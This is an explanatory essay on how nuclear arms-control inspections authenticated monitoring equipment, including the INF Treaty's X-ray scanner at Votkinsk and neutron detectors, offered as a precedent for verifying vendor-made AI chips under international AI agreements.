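# Equipment authentication in nuclear arms control as a precedent for trusting vendor-made AI chips

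## Why monitoring equipment must satisfy two distrustful sides

Verification, in arms control, means checking that a state does what it promised in a treaty. Satellites can do some of this without the state's help, such as counting missile silos, but they cannot see into closed containers. Some nuclear agreements therefore send people with instruments into the other side's factories, bases and stores. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, carried out its first field inspection in 1962. Washington and Moscow later provided for neutron detectors and other instruments in their own treaties.

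Every such inspection has two parties. The host is the side being inspected, and the equipment operates on its territory. The monitor is the state or agency doing the inspecting, and it relies on the equipment's data.

The host worries that the instrument will collect too much. A radiation detector good enough to recognise a warhead also picks up clues to the warhead's design, and a foreign electronics cabinet inside a weapons plant could hide a transmitter. The monitor worries that the instrument will report whatever the host wants. A remedy for one worry tends to aggravate the other, because the more the host restricts access to the instrument, the less the monitor can find out about it.

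### A box with a green light and a red light

In a simplified case, a host has dismantled a warhead and declares that a sealed container holds more than two kilograms of its plutonium. The monitor may not open the container, because the shape and exact mass of the plutonium are secret. Instead, the host's staff put the container into a metal box fitted with radiation detectors. A small computer in the box calculates the mass and switches on a green light if it is above two kilograms or a red light if it is below. The monitor sees only the light. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, call this kind of result an attribute, a secret quantity that becomes harmless once the instrument reports only whether it is above or below a threshold.

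The shielding, the software that withholds the raw data, and the rules about who may touch the box together form an information barrier, a combination of technology and procedures that lets a sensitive measurement produce only an agreed unclassified result. In 2007, Britain and Norway set out to build a simple and fairly cheap one together, as the UK government (2010) told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

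A badly built box could still leak information through radio emissions, or through a memory chip that keeps the measurement after someone cuts the power. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, points to a less obvious leak through the counting time. Detectors collect enough radiation from a strong source sooner than from a weak one, so the delay before the green light comes on reveals something about the contents, even if the light is correct.

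The monitoring party's main problem is a hidden switch, a feature that makes the box perform properly in tests and falsify its results in real use. Geelhood (2001) describes how hardware or software could respond to an outside trigger signal by making the box show green for an item that should turn it red. Testing the box on known radioactive sources will not expose the switch unless the host also sends the signal, which a cheating host has no reason to do. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, conclude that such testing can find a design error, a manufacturing error or a broken part, but not a box that someone has carefully rigged.

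The information barrier makes this worse. A monitor's physicist might notice something wrong in the full radiation spectrum, but the barrier shows only a green light. MacArthur and colleagues remark that a barrier that excels at protecting the host's secrets also excels at hiding from the monitor anything that could confirm the host's declaration.

Certification is the host's process of gaining confidence that the equipment is safe and reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed. Safety matters because the equipment may have to operate close to a warhead. Authentication is the monitor's process of gaining confidence that the equipment works as specified and has no hidden features that falsify its results.

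The two processes have different standards of confidence. The host wants complete confidence, since it cannot take back a secret, while the usual American definition grants the monitor only "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues give two reasons why this is less lopsided than it looks: the host of one visit will be the monitor of the next, and either side can veto a design that fails to satisfy it. The veto is a real safeguard, but the argument from taking turns is weaker because it holds only in reciprocal treaties. A state under IAEA safeguards, for example, never inspects the IAEA.

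In *Authentication Procedures*, a report by a working group of American government experts, Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) expect the cost and time of authentication to rise ever more steeply as the monitor requires more confidence, without confidence ever reaching 100 percent. They therefore recommend building monitoring equipment from simple, fully documented parts, leaving out every function that the measurement does not need, and choosing an old processor over a new one with many features, even at some loss of performance.

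### One word with two meanings

American and IAEA documents use the word "authentication" differently. American arms-control specialists apply it to equipment, as above. The IAEA (2022), in its safeguards glossary, applies it to data, where authentication measures assure the agency that information is genuine and comes from a particular instrument. The glossary calls the formal evaluation of an instrument's own security "vulnerability assessment", but Kouzes and colleagues use that term mainly for the host's search for leaks.

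After British and American experts held a workshop in 2009, the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), which looks after the American warhead stockpile, reported that "authentication" means different things to different communities, even among people who might expect to share an outlook. Tolk (2015) uses the word for both jobs in *Authentication in Arms Control*.

It is safer to keep "authentication" for the equipment and to use "data authentication" for proof that a record came from a given instrument at a given time and that nobody has altered it since. The distinction matters because a box with a hidden switch could send each result to the monitor's capital in a form that no one can forge, and the monitor would then have a genuine record of a false green light.

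### Who supplies the instrument

If the monitor supplies the equipment, it knows what is inside, but the host has to admit a foreign machine to a sensitive building. MacArthur and colleagues put most IAEA inspections in this category. The agency designs, builds and authenticates the instrument, and the host then gets a chance to certify it. The United States, as the monitor, also brought its own X-ray scanner to the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk.

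When the host supplies the equipment, the host's secrets are about as safe as they can be. But the monitor has to check every circuit board, because the party with a motive to cheat built the equipment, and MacArthur and colleagues note that the monitor's opportunity to examine it is often very constrained. Kouzes and Fuller consider host supply the most likely arrangement wherever the measured item is secret, and American laboratories used it when they demonstrated a system for measuring warhead material at Los Alamos in August 2000.

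Joint development lets the host and the monitor both know the whole design, and neither may insert a "black box", meaning any part that the other does not fully understand. But each side also wants to be the last to inspect the finished machine in private, to make sure the other has added nothing, and only one of them can be last.

MacArthur and colleagues propose using random selection to get round this. The two sides build several identical copies, and the host certifies all of them. The monitor then picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home and examine as thoroughly as it likes. Suppose there are ten copies, the host has rigged five, and the monitor takes one home. The host cheats undetected only if the copy in use is rigged and the copy taken home is clean, which happens with probability 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 percent. Half the time, the monitor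 takes home a rigged copy. Rigging more or fewer than five would lower the host's odds. If the monitor takes two copies home, the host's best odds drop to 17.5 percent. These figures assume that the monitor's laboratory would recognise a rigged copy, which is a large assumption for a modern microchip.

A third party could instead supply the equipment or take over some of the monitor's duties. MacArthur and colleagues mention the IAEA for the second role. Both sides then have to trust the third party, and each will wonder whether the other has compromised it. Parts can also come from the ordinary market. Tolk recommends "blind buys", anonymous purchases of processors, memory chips and even compilers (the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run), so that an adversary does not know which items to alter. This works for parts that thousands of customers buy, but it offers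 no protection if the manufacturer has put the same hidden feature into every unit.

### Seals, custody and signatures

Choosing equipment at random does not help if the host can swap the chosen copy overnight, so monitors rely on seals. A seal is a tamper-indicating device, which shows that someone has opened a cabinet but does not prevent it. The IAEA uses passive seals, which have no electronics and carry a unique number and unique markings, and active seals, which run on a battery, continuously monitor a loop of cable or optical fibre, and log each opening and closing. The inspector has to examine the seal, the container and the way they are joined, since a thief may find it easier to cut through the back of the cabinet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI that borrows from nuclear practice, puts the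 number of seals at nuclear facilities above 23,000.

Seals, cameras and logbooks together support a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where an item has been, who had access to it and whether anyone could have changed or replaced it. The monitor needs this record for the box, its spare parts and its test sources as much as for the warhead. Because the record is hard to maintain inside a building the host controls, Kouzes and colleagues want seals and video surveillance used together, so that a cheat has to defeat two different kinds of defence at once.

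For data, a digital signature serves as the seal. The instrument holds a private key, a very long secret number, and combines it with the contents of each record to calculate a short string of digits, the signature. Anyone with the matching public key, a second number that the owner can share freely, can check whether a signature and record belong together. If someone changes a single digit of the record, the two no longer match. Computing the private key from the public one would take impractically long. If each record includes the time and a running number, the monitor can also spot missing records and old ones that someone has sent again.

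Signing keeps the record readable, so the host can see what leaves its territory. Encryption scrambles the contents for anyone without the right key, so a host without that key can't see what is being sent.

The signature proves only that someone or something holding the private key signed these exact digits. It doesn't prove that the key has no second copy or that the digits describe the plutonium. In *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, a talk in Beijing, Marleau (2015) described the difficulty with digital equipment as one of ownership. The host will want to own the computer and vet it thoroughly, which leaves the inspector wondering how to gain confidence that the code does what it should.

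### Remote attestation and the root of trust

Remote attestation answers part of the inspector's question. It is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. In a typical design, the chip starts by running code that the manufacturer has fixed in the silicon. This code computes a fingerprint of the next layer of software before handing control to it, and that layer does the same for the one above. The chip then signs the fingerprints together with a random number that the party checking the chip has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. That party compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects.

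The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, names the roles in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An "Attester" produces "Evidence" about itself, a "Verifier" appraises the evidence against a policy, and a "Relying Party" uses the appraisal to decide whether to trust the attester. For instance, a bank's computer might refuse to deal with a machine in an unknown state. The evidence can cover firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware), the operating system, application code and security settings, according to the IETF's working draft *SEAT Use Cases* (2026). In an arms-control setting, the attester would be a chip in the host's building and the relying party would be the monitor, but it is less obvious who should act as verifier.

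Each check in this sequence depends on an earlier one. The root of trust is the component or party whose honesty one has to assume before checking anything else. For the box with two lights, the monitor can keep the root of trust largely under its own control. In Tolk's procedure, it compares the hardware with a "golden copy" that it bought through a channel it trusts. For an attesting chip, the root of trust is the private key and the first piece of code. Both normally come from the vendor, the company that designs the chip and controls its keys and firmware, and the vendor is subject to some state's law.

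This matters for AI because there may be little else to inspect. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure the uranium, whereas inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical traces to separate permitted computations from prohibited ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a similar contrast between nuclear verification, which rests on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and AI, which has no equivalent. The contrast is fair when inspectors measure uranium directly, but it is weaker when they see only a green light and have to trust the host's electronics to have interpreted the measurement correctly.

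Proposals for AI chips that rival states could both trust run into the supply problem again. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that the hardware vendor usually approves which system software a chip will run. They think it may be feasible to give the monitor that power by changing the keys, but they list the monitor's distrust of chip designers and manufacturers as a separate challenge, especially between the United States and China. If an American vendor's chip is in an American data centre under Chinese inspection, it amounts to host supply, and the Chinese side has to fear a hidden switch. If the same chip is in a Chinese data centre under American inspection, it amounts to monitor supply, and the Chinese side has to fear spying. A treaty on AI may have to rely on statements that such a chip signs with a key the vendor installed,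 so a rival state would need good reason to believe them.

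## The American X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. Each side had to destroy its stock and build no more. Inspectors could watch the destruction, but confirming that production had stopped was harder, especially at a Soviet factory that still made a very similar missile.

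The factory was the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city of 100,000 people in the Urals. It had assembled the SS-20, a two-stage missile that the treaty banned, and it still assembled the SS-25, a three-stage intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter in a history of the American inspections, the two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. Inside the canister, inspectors could tell them apart by the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25.

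The treaty dealt with this through portal monitoring, the continuous inspection of everything that leaves a plant through its agreed exits. The United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at the Votkinsk gate, day and night, for up to 13 years, but they could not enter the plant. According to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the United States had particularly insisted on this arrangement. The first 24 inspectors arrived on 2 July 1988 under Colonel Douglas Englund and patrolled a 4.7-kilometre perimeter. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes how they worked in pairs and wrote their measurements on agreed forms for a monthly report. Each side kept an original of the report.

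Inspectors could not tell which missile was in a canister by measuring the outside. Neutron detectors, which the treaty let them use at missile bases, would not have helped because the missiles left the factory without their warheads. The treaty therefore gave the Americans two ways to look inside. Eight times a year, they could have a canister opened and examine the missile in place. They could also image the contents of every canister that the Soviets declared to hold a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. Soviet negotiators in Geneva had proposed the imaging devices.

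Eight random openings a year would deter cheating but could easily miss it. If the plant shipped a hypothetical 80 canisters a year and one held an SS-20, the Americans would have a one in ten chance of opening it. If five held SS-20s, the chance of opening at least one would be about 42 percent. Scanning every canister would avoid relying on a sample, and Washington did not regard its monitoring at Votkinsk as fully operational until it could scan them all.

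Bechtel National, an American engineering company, supplied the scanner, called CargoScan. Its X-ray source came from Varian Associates and its imaging system from American Science and Engineering. A cable mechanism pulled the railcar slowly past the fixed source, which sent a thin vertical fan of X-rays through the car and the missile to an array of detectors. A computer built the image one narrow column at a time.

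The Americans had supplied the scanner, so the difficulty was on the Soviet side. Soviet officials had to let a powerful X-ray source operate at the gate of a secret factory and scan a missile that was about to enter service.

### Bringing the equipment in

The treaty listed the kinds of equipment the Americans could install but left most of the technical detail for later. A joint body in Geneva, the Special Verification Commission, worked on it for well over a year. Representatives of the two governments signed the resulting *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* on 21 December 1989.

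One of its annexes gives the maker and model of nearly everything the Americans would first install at Votkinsk, including the infrared sensors that measured passing vehicles, the traffic lights, the radio antenna and an IBM industrial computer with 512 kilobytes of memory. Only cables and office supplies are listed simply "as required". If a part broke, the Americans could replace it with a different one, provided that both sides agreed at the time that it had a similar purpose and similar characteristics. Such a replacement did not count as an amendment, so it did not have to go back to the negotiators.

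A model number shows the host what a part should be but does not rule out an extra circuit inside the case, so the memorandum also set rules for shipments to the site. At least ten days before a delivery, the American embassy in Moscow had to provide an inventory listing the weight and dimensions of each large unit and the contents of each shipping container, matched to entries in the annex. The embassy also had to state where at the site each major item would go. Every container on a pallet carried its own packing list.

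Soviet officials could then choose to examine the cargo at the airport or at Votkinsk, with American inspectors present. After an examination at the airport, the Americans repacked the cargo and both sides sealed it. The Americans could watch it whenever it moved between vehicles. At Votkinsk, the two sides checked the seals together, and the inspectors opened the containers in front of their Soviet escorts. The two sides then compared the contents with the annex and drew up a joint inventory, which both had to sign before the Americans could start installing and using the equipment.

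The double seals meant that neither side could get a last private look at the equipment. This suited the Americans better than the Soviets, since the Americans had built the machine at home and had no need to open it again, while the Soviets could examine it only with Americans present.

In return, the Americans had to provide installation drawings and manuals, and discuss them with Soviet officials before doing the work they described. The same applied to documents for operating, repairing and further testing the equipment, and to any later changes to those documents. Soviet staff could watch installation, testing and operation. If it turned out at any stage that a device "can perform, or does perform, functions unconnected with the inspection requirements", the Americans had to stop using it and take it out of the country, even if nobody had misused it. The same rule covered the portable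 equipment that inspectors brought through the point of entry.

The rule for radios is an example of this test. Inspectors walking the perimeter could carry their own radios only if these had no components that let them work on any frequency except the agreed one, and the Soviet side could examine the radios at any time. Until such radios arrived, the inspectors had to use ones that the Soviet side supplied and controlled. A host can check a single-frequency radio fairly thoroughly, much more so than a computer.

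Once the equipment was in place, the treaty forbade the host to interfere with it or to restrict the inspectors' access to it. The inspectors ran the cameras, the gates and the scanner, although the parties had to agree on each camera's field of view.

### What the X-ray could show

CargoScan had no information barrier, so American inspectors would see an actual X-ray picture. The parties instead limited which parts of the missile could appear in it.

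The permitted window was 339 centimetres long. It covered the cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage, which was 307 centimetres long according to the memorandum, plus a margin of 25 centimetres on the side where imaging began and 7 centimetres on the other. The window consisted of two strips, one along the top and one along the bottom, each reaching from the outer surface of the canister to a line 69.5 centimetres from the missile's centre line. The band between them, 139 centimetres high, had to be left out of the image.

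This was enough to measure the stage. The motor casing curves inwards at each end, and the curve crosses the edge of the permitted strip at both the top and the bottom. The image had to show all four crossing points well away from its extreme edges, where the quality might be poor. The distance between the front and back points depends on the length of the stage. At a nominal resolution of 7.2 millimetres, the 20-centimetre difference between an SS-20 and an SS-25 would span nearly 28 pixels. The inspectors could therefore identify the missile from its outline without seeing the middle of the motor.

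Several steps kept the image inside the window. Soviet staff fixed markers to the outside of the railcar, and the inspectors had to turn the beam on when the first marker came into view of a sensor and off at the second. The Americans set the height of the detector array using Soviet figures, with the Soviet side present to confirm the setting. The Soviet side could also put up its own shielding to keep the X-rays off other parts of the missile. On a 50-hertz power supply, the railcar moved at 15 centimetres per second, so scanning the window would take about 23 seconds.

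These arrangements gave the host considerable influence over the monitor's image. A dishonest host might have tried to place the markers so that the end of a short second stage fell outside the frame. The requirement to show the four points guarded against this, because the Americans could repeat the scan if the image did not contain the agreed part of the missile. They also still had their eight openings a year.

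The markers and shields were meant to confine the beam, and radiation detectors on the railcar recorded where it went. The parties planned to test two types of detector within three months of installing the scanner. Ionisation chambers measure the electric charge that radiation releases in a gas, and thermoluminescent sensors store energy from radiation and give it off as light when heated. If the parties could not agree on one type, they could use both.

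The detectors stayed in a tamper-resistant container under joint control. Before each scan, an inspector and an escort checked that every detector read zero, picked two at random, exposed them to a known dose and read the results together. Soviet staff then attached the detectors to the side of the railcar facing the source, some inside the permitted area and some outside, and both sides recorded the number and position of each one. After the scan, the two sides read the thermoluminescent sensors together and the ionisation chambers in turn, with the Soviet side first. If X-rays had reached beyond the permitted area, the inspectors had to erase the image from the machine's memory while Soviet staff watched, scan the railcar again, and explain what had happened in the monthly report.

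These detectors gave the Soviet side an independent check on the American machine that did not require understanding CargoScan's software. The Soviet side could also use its own instruments to measure the power of the X-rays and record when the beam went on and off, as long as this did not spoil the image. The Americans had to tell the Soviet side before switching on the source, even for a test. The memorandum allowed a similar check when missiles were weighed during other INF inspections. If the host chose to hang a missile from a lifting device, it could connect its own load cell in line with the inspectors' load cell, so that both measured the same weight at the same time.

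The host could check the scanner against agreed numbers, which included the spectrum of X-ray energies, the length of each pulse, the minimum distance between the source and the railcar, and a maximum dose rate, which on a 50-hertz supply was 670 rads per minute at one metre from the source. A rough calculation from these limits gives a dose of about a tenth of a rad per scan at any one point on the near side of the railcar, less than that from a typical hospital CT scan. That suggests the X-rays posed little danger to the missile's solid fuel, assuming that the machine stayed within its limits and the railcar kept moving. Soviet engineers had the right to measure whether the machine was within its limits, and they could see whether the railcar was moving.

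If the scanner broke down and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave without a scan. This protected the plant's deliveries from an unreliable machine and kept the Americans from holding up a shipment by declaring a fault. But if the fault resulted from Soviet actions or from events outside anyone's control, the railcar had to wait until the scanner worked again, so the Soviets would have delayed their own missile by sabotaging the scanner.

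If an image was too poor to show whether the canister held an SS-20, the Americans had the right to check the equipment against objective criteria, which the two sides were to agree on when they installed it. If the equipment was working properly, the inspectors scanned again; if not, the four-hour limit applied again. Each image stayed in permanent storage at the portal, and the inspectors made two paper copies for the monthly report. An inspector and a Soviet escort signed both copies, so neither government could later claim that a different picture came from that railcar.

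### The dispute of February and March 1990

CargoScan was late. In the summer of 1989, Soviet officials still had to approve its technical documents and complete its buildings, and the Americans still had to deliver and test it. The modules were in place by mid-November. After the signing in December, the Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested the scanner and declared it ready in February.

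The Soviet side did not agree, and in late February its officials raised concerns about the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point and argued that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised the machine and how it would be used. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalled in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviets were unsure about the machine's operating parameters and worried about what a powerful X-ray might do to the solid fuel and what design details it might reveal.

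On 1 March, the plant announced that a railcar carrying a missile would be leaving. The Americans took their usual measurements, and Peterson asked to scan it. The Soviets refused to move the railcar to a scanner they had not yet accepted. The two sides agreed to put the railcar in an inspection building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly while officials in Moscow and Washington tried to resolve the dispute.

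The wait lasted eight days. Two American newspaper columnists claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on unarmed American technicians, which Lifflander denies. By his account, the guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and at one point laid them on the floor to toss a foam football around with the inspectors. The Soviet Defence Ministry fined the plant for late deliveries. Soviet officials told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would like to contribute.

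On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the railcar would leave at once and that others would follow without a scan. Peterson objected that this denied the United States its rights under the treaty. He asked for photographs and used the right to have the canister opened. Lifflander and his colleagues shone their flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, as an SS-25 should have. The railcar then left. Two more railcars with missiles left the same day over American objections. The inspectors examined those two by hand but apparently did not see inside the canisters.

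Secretary of State James Baker protested in a letter to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets*, in the Los Angeles Times, described the letter as believed to be the highest-level complaint about the treaty so far. The newspaper linked Baker's protest to domestic politics. East Germany had just turned out to have 24 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, another banned type, and the administration feared that conservative critics would use both episodes against the arms treaties it hoped to sign that year. The newspaper's account is not entirely reliable. It puts the signing of the memorandum more than a year before the dispute, but the gap was less than three months. It also dates the departure of the railcars to Saturday the 10th, while Lifflander gives Friday the 9th.

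The two governments then sent delegations of experts to Votkinsk, led by George Look, who represented the American defence secretary on the Special Verification Commission, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defence industry. They spent five days going through the machine and its procedures with the people who worked there. They agreed on technical and operational steps to meet the Soviet concerns, and the American side was satisfied that CargoScan could still do everything the memorandum provided for. By the end of March, the inspectors were scanning railcars under the new procedures. Washington classed the episode as a treaty "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

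It remains unclear what the experts changed. Lifflander writes only that officials resolved the remaining differences. The Los Angeles Times reported a Soviet complaint that some technical factors did not match the memorandum's description, but it did not identify those factors, so it is hard to judge whether the machine departed from the agreed specification or the Soviet side was stalling. The broad Soviet aim is better documented. Moscow wanted to ensure that the scanner would not photograph more of the missile than it needed to establish its dimensions.

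The memorandum suggests some possible sticking points. It lists two tape drives by maker and model, but they belong to the inspectors' data centre. It describes CargoScan's X-ray beam in pages of detail, but its computing hardware only as "data processing equipment". If the scanner also wrote its images to tape, erasing an excessive image from its memory might leave a second copy. That would explain why tape storage worried the Soviet side, though this is only a guess.

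The memorandum was also vague about when scanning could begin. The Americans could cite the rule allowing them to use equipment once both sides had signed the inventory, while the Soviets could cite matters still to be settled jointly after installation, such as the choice of radiation detectors and the criteria for an acceptable image. The three months for testing the detectors had not ended by 1 March. No clause specified who would declare the scanner ready.

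The negotiators had specified the permitted window to the centimetre, but the dispute still broke out ten weeks after they signed. The specifications did not settle how the Soviet side would satisfy itself that the finished machine matched them. The dispute ended when people with the authority to change the procedures visited and could discuss the machine in front of it. Until then, the right to open a canister limited the damage, at least for the first missile.

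### Opening the containers at Magna

The Soviet Union had its own monitoring post in the United States, at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah. No American factory was assembling a missile that resembled a banned one, so the negotiators chose Magna for reciprocity. The plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, a banned American missile, from 1982 to 1987. Colonel Anatoly Samarin and 21 Soviet inspectors took up their posts there on the same day the Americans reached Votkinsk.

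Magna was busier than Votkinsk, with 400 to 500 vehicles entering and leaving in an average week. It also had two exits besides the main portal, while Votkinsk had a single portal with one road and one rail line. Yet the Soviet equipment at Magna was much simpler. The Los Angeles Times (1989) counted 28 American television cameras at Votkinsk and four Soviet ones at Magna. The Americans measured vehicles with an infrared scanner connected to a computer, and the Soviets used a long pole with black and white stripes.

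There was no X-ray scanner at Magna either. Under the memorandum, any vehicle that could carry a cargo at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter had to leave through the portal, and the Americans had to open the vehicle there. Soviet inspectors could look inside and measure the cargo. If the cargo was a missile stage of that size, they could see and measure the stage itself, outside its shipping container or with the container open. Vehicles carrying explosives, such as nitroglycerin transporters, passed without stopping once the inspectors had had one chance to measure each type.

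Either side could end this arrangement by giving notice. The Soviet Union would then have at least nine months to install an imager. The right to look into containers would continue during that time and, if the work took longer, until the imager was running. The conditions for installing an imager seem to reflect the difficulties at Votkinsk. The Soviet side would first have to explain which design features prevented the machine from imaging forbidden parts of a missile, how it would store and review its data, and how its safety systems worked. The parties would have to agree on how to use it, and the Americans would put up the building. The conditions also limited the detail in the images by requiring a nominal resolution "not better than" 10 millimetres.

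The memorandum does not explain why the Americans preferred to open their containers. One reason may be that opening a container reveals less than X-raying it, since an inspector with a tape measure sees only the outside of a rocket motor, while X-rays can reach the inside. Opening also avoids the need for the host to examine a foreign machine and for the monitor to defend it. It is less suitable when the outside of the object is secret, and at Votkinsk the Soviet side accepted it for complete missiles only eight times a year.

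Inspectors sometimes used equipment made in the country they were inspecting. For INF inspections at other American sites, the memorandum lists Polaroid cameras and General Electrodynamics portable scales among the Soviet inspectors' equipment. Both makers were American, and the American inspectors had the same model of scale. The Soviet Union could accept a host-country product because a scale is easy to test. The host could put a known load on it before each weighing while the inspectors watched, and both sides then read the result. An image from a computer cannot be checked as simply.

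### Data authentication and the end of scanning

Both portals relied more on people than on cryptography. Inspectors sat next to their own machines, colleagues relieved them at the end of each shift, and both sides signed the same documents. Data authentication matters more when no inspector is present to see the instrument produce a record.

The INF Treaty gave the monitoring side the right to use "data authentication devices" as necessary, and the memorandum confirmed that either side could install them later, once both had agreed on their characteristics and how to use them. Like the rules for the Magna imager, the clause granted a right but left the technical details to be settled later.

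The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, went further on data but less far on imaging. Its equipment list, the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*, includes data authentication devices for American monitors at the portal, the road exits, the perimeter and the operations centre, but the Soviet list does not mention them. Soviet monitors could send data from their operations centre by satellite or over dedicated telephone lines, but without encryption.

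Neither list includes an X-ray imager. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which ran the American inspections, explained in *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* (2007) that START did not allow X-ray imaging. Monitors at Votkinsk instead measured and visually inspected each canister and recorded the missile's unique identifier. DTRA does not give a reason for leaving the scanner out. START's limits depended on counting permitted missiles, so telling an SS-25 from an SS-20 probably mattered less. American monitors began work at Votkinsk under START in January 1995 and stayed on after 31 May 2001, when the INF portal inspections ended, and with them the right to use CargoScan.

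## Neutron detectors under the INF, START and New START treaties

CargoScan checked missiles as they left the factory, but American inspectors also visited Soviet missile bases under the INF Treaty, and the bases had no scanner. The Soviets might have hidden banned SS-20s in some of the canisters at a base for SS-25s. Missiles at the bases carried warheads, unlike those leaving the factory, so inspectors could tell the two types apart by their neutron radiation. The plutonium in the warheads gives off neutrons, which pass through the canister wall. The SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, so their radiation differed in strength and pattern.

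According to Sandia Lab News, Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons, designed the inspectors' portable detector in the late 1980s to distinguish missiles that the treaty banned from those it allowed.

A portable detector poses a greater risk to the host than a scanner that stays at the factory gate. Inspectors brought the detector into an operational base, used it about half a metre from a canister holding a nuclear warhead, and left with the readings. A hidden recorder could have stored more detail than the two sides had agreed, and a hidden transmitter could have given away the position of a mobile missile. The kit's electronic counter was a modified commercial model, so Soviet engineers could not check it by buying another one from the manufacturer. The Americans had to worry about what might happen to the detector between inspections, because it stayed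 in the Soviet Union.

### What the detector measured

Before any inspections with the detector, the two sides needed reference neutron readings for each type of missile. Under the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, the Soviet side presented nine canisters each of SS-20s and SS-25s, and the Americans chose two of each. Soviet staff then took the measurements while the Americans watched. They measured at 57 points on a half-metre grid under the front of the canister, at nine points along the top and at seven on a vertical line beside it. They took at least two readings at each point, which made at least 584 for the four missiles. Afterwards, the Americans picked one canister of each type to be opened, to confirm that it held the right missile.

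An ordinary inspection used far fewer points, which limited what the inspectors could learn about any one warhead. They could choose up to ten points from the grid and up to four along the top. If every result was within 50 percent of the SS-25 benchmark, they accepted the missile as an SS-25. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors also picked one canister at each site to be opened regardless of the readings.

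The 50 percent rule applied to readings that were too low as well as too high, so it gave the Americans some protection against sabotage. A dead or weakened detector would have produced readings far below the benchmark, and the Soviet side would have had to open its canisters. To hide an SS-20, someone would have had to make the detector give plausible SS-25 readings for it at whichever points the inspectors chose.

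### Examination and storage at the point of entry

American inspectors entered the Soviet Union through Moscow or Ulan-Ude, where Soviet escorts examined their equipment on each arrival, with the inspectors present. As at Votkinsk, the escorts had to decide whether an item could do anything unconnected with the inspection. If they thought it could, the American team leader could explain why the team needed it. If the escorts remained unconvinced, the item could not go to the base, and both team leaders recorded their views and sent both versions to their governments. The item went back to the inspectors' aircraft or, if there was no aircraft, the host impounded it in a secure store at the point of entry.

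The same store held equipment that the inspectors left between visits. It had a dual-key system, so its door could be opened only when both sides were present. Inside, the equipment sat in containers with the monitor's own locks and seals. The seals mattered because the store was on the host's territory, and the host might have been able to get in without using the door.

### Buying one detector in three

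An examination at an airport is enough for a tape measure, but it can't establish much about a box of electronics. The memorandum therefore set out a longer procedure for the American detectors:

1. The Americans brought three detectors into the country. The Soviet side chose one and bought it, and the other two went into the store.
2. The Soviet side had 30 days to study the detector it had bought. It then had to say whether the Americans could use detectors of that type in inspections.
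3. On an agreed date, 30 to 90 days after the delivery, the Soviet side began to examine the other two. It could partly dismantle them, but only with the Americans present and only by methods that did no damage. It had five days to finish.
4. Before taking the detectors to a base, the Americans could test them to make sure that the examination had not impaired them.

Detectors that the Americans delivered later for storage went through the same five-day examination.

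Buying a detector let Soviet engineers cut it open in their own laboratory with no Americans in the room, which joint examination did not allow. They could do this because they did not have to return it in working order. The examination of the other two could not start until the 30 days were up, so by then the engineers could already know what the inside should look like.

It was important that the host chose which detector was sold, because the Americans could otherwise have sold a clean one and kept two altered ones for the bases. With the Soviet side choosing, an American team that had altered one of the three would have had a one in three chance of selling the altered one. The roles are reversed in the random selection that MacArthur and colleagues propose, but the side that could have rigged the copies still does not choose which one the other side takes apart.

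The choice did not protect the Soviet side against a feature that the Americans had built into all three detectors, which it could catch only by finding it in the one it had bought. The purchase also did not make the Americans more confident in the two detectors that stayed in the store. They knew how Sandia had built them, but not whether anyone had changed them since.

### A broken seal or a faulty detector

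On arrival, an inspection team had up to four hours to examine the sealed containers and the detectors inside, with a Soviet escort present. The memorandum required at least two detectors in storage, so the inspectors could still have a working one if another failed. If they found an intact container with a working detector, they used that detector.

If either side concluded that someone had tampered with all the containers, or if the only detectors in intact containers did not work, the team used a detector it had brought, once the host had examined it. In that case, the team could take up to 12 hours longer to name the base it wanted to inspect while the host examined the replacement.

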